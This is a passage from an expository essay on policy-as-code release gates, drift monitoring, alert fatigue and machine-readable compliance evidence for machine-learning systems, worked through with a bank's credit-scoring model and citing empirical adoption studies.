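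*An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) classified 399 public repositories that use these tools and were active in 2024. Six were for running machine-learning systems and one was an AI research project, together less than 2 per cent. The largest group, 37 per cent, was tutorials, demonstrations and other documentation. The sample may miss later growth and provides little evidence about private code at banks. Even so, the technique had barely reached AI projects two years after Tidjon and Khomh called for continuous checks in their 2022 review, which proposed EthicsOps.

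A repository can contain a policy file that nothing enforces. Opdebeeck's team examined 70 repositories closely. In 21 per cent of them, checks ran automatically whenever a developer submitted a change, and in 34 per cent they ran when someone installed software on a cluster of servers. In 23 per cent, a person had to start the check or connect it to another tool. Most repositories in that group offered collections of rules for others to reuse, so their owners were not necessarily careless. An auditor should still ask when a rule runs as well as what it requires.

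The rules also need some maintenance. After a project adopted policy files, changes to them made up a median of 2.5 per cent of all changes, and typically a quarter of the developers took part. In a sample of 363 such changes, 21 per cent made a policy stricter, 16 per cent relaxed one and 17 per cent fixed a mistake in one. A bank's gate could therefore be wrong for months without anyone noticing, or become more lenient shortly before a difficult launch. The bank should record changes to the rules as carefully as changes to the model, and someone other than the developers should approve them. It should also describe each policy clearly. Of 3,957 policy descriptions, 1,706 were too generic to classify, some no more informative than "check", and an ombudsman would learn little from them.

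The effort of adopting a tool also matters to machine-learning teams. Zampetti's paper, *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?* (2026), found experiment trackers far more common in its 53,925 repositories than tools for organising pipelines or monitoring models. Nirujan and colleagues attribute this difference to the effort of adoption. A developer can add an experiment tracker in a few lines of code, while the other tools may require new dependencies and a reorganised pipeline. Zampetti's paper also cites an earlier study of two automation tools on GitHub, which concluded that few projects had adopted such practices at scale.

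A release gate takes little work to add if the bank already has a pipeline, because the engine and the place to run it exist. A bank whose data scientists email finished models to the IT department would have to build the pipeline first.

### Alarms that nobody answers

A gate checks a model once, but the incoming data can change the next day. Monitoring software can detect such changes quickly, usually faster than people respond to them. Reda and colleagues (2025) built a phishing detector that identified shifts in its data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second.

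Leest and colleagues (2026), whose study Nirujan's team reviews, found that badly calibrated monitoring produces many alarms with little guidance on what they mean. Staff who repeatedly find nothing wrong begin to ignore the alarms, a problem known as alert fatigue, and some teams switch the monitoring off. If the bank tracks 40 measurements and each gives a false alarm one day in 100, staff will face 146 false alarms a year. With two real faults in the same year, about one alarm in 74 would be genuine. Loosening the limits so that each measurement gives a false alarm one day in 1,000 would cut the false alarms to about 15 a year, but the bank might then notice a real fault later, and each day of delay would mean another 100 wrongful refusals.

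Adding information to an alarm can help more than changing its limit. In a separate study, Leest and colleagues map which parts of a system affect which others, so that software can trace an alarm to its probable source. The duty manager can act on an alarm that reads "refusals up 12 per cent, mostly blank incomes, new form since Monday". To help developers choose what to measure, Lewis and colleagues (2023) built Augur, a tool that deliberately alters the data during development and records which measurements change as the model gets worse. The bank could do the same before release by blanking the income field in some test applications and checking whether any alarm goes off.

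Organisations have used few of these designs for long, and Nirujan and colleagues call for studies that track their cost, reliability and adoption over time. *LAAF*, which draws on a different set of studies, reports that researchers have argued for most mechanisms without measuring their effects.

*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) reports the test closest to the credit case. The paper adds 16 properties for AI to OSCAL and presents a pipeline that produces compliance evidence while a model trains. It tests the pipeline on a credit scoring model and on software that outlines structures in medical images. The paper contrasts this with the usual practice of writing reports by hand, which may leave an auditor with evidence that is six months old. Fresher evidence is an improvement, but a trial during training cannot show whether the pipeline still works after three years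 of staff turnover, or whether its output helps anyone resolve a complaint.

### Whether automation leaves more time for judgement

Critics can argue that automatic checks lead teams to work on whatever is easy to check, since those are the conditions they must meet to pass. A program can test for a signature far more easily than for a good reason. The policy files that Opdebeeck's team collected are consistent with this criticism, as most of them govern servers and security settings. Passing every check may also reassure managers about problems that the checks don't cover. The credit model could have valid signatures, a complete log and an authorised approver, and still reject every self-employed applicant who left a box empty.

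Defenders of automatic checks reply that software should do the routine checking so that people can focus on the rest. If a reviewer has three hours for each release and spends two of them comparing version numbers and looking for missing files, automating those tasks would triple the time she has to ask who might leave a field blank. Software is also better at routine checks because people get bored repeating them.

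The reply depends on whether the bank gives the two hours to the reviewer or cuts the review to one hour and saves the money. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* cites a finding that regulatory software reduced compliance costs by 40 to 70 per cent. This shows that the savings can be large, but not that anyone spent them on harder questions. The two studies of policy files do not show how reviewers use the time either, because they examined only code.

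The objection is therefore a good reason to protect the time for review, though not to check signatures by hand. The bank could build that protection into the gate. The software in *Executable Governance for AI* already marks which rules a program can test. The pipeline could send each of the other rules to a named reviewer as a question. It could then hold the release until she has answered in writing and a colleague from outside the development team has read her answers. She could still answer carelessly, but the colleague would have a chance to object before the bank used the model to refuse anyone.
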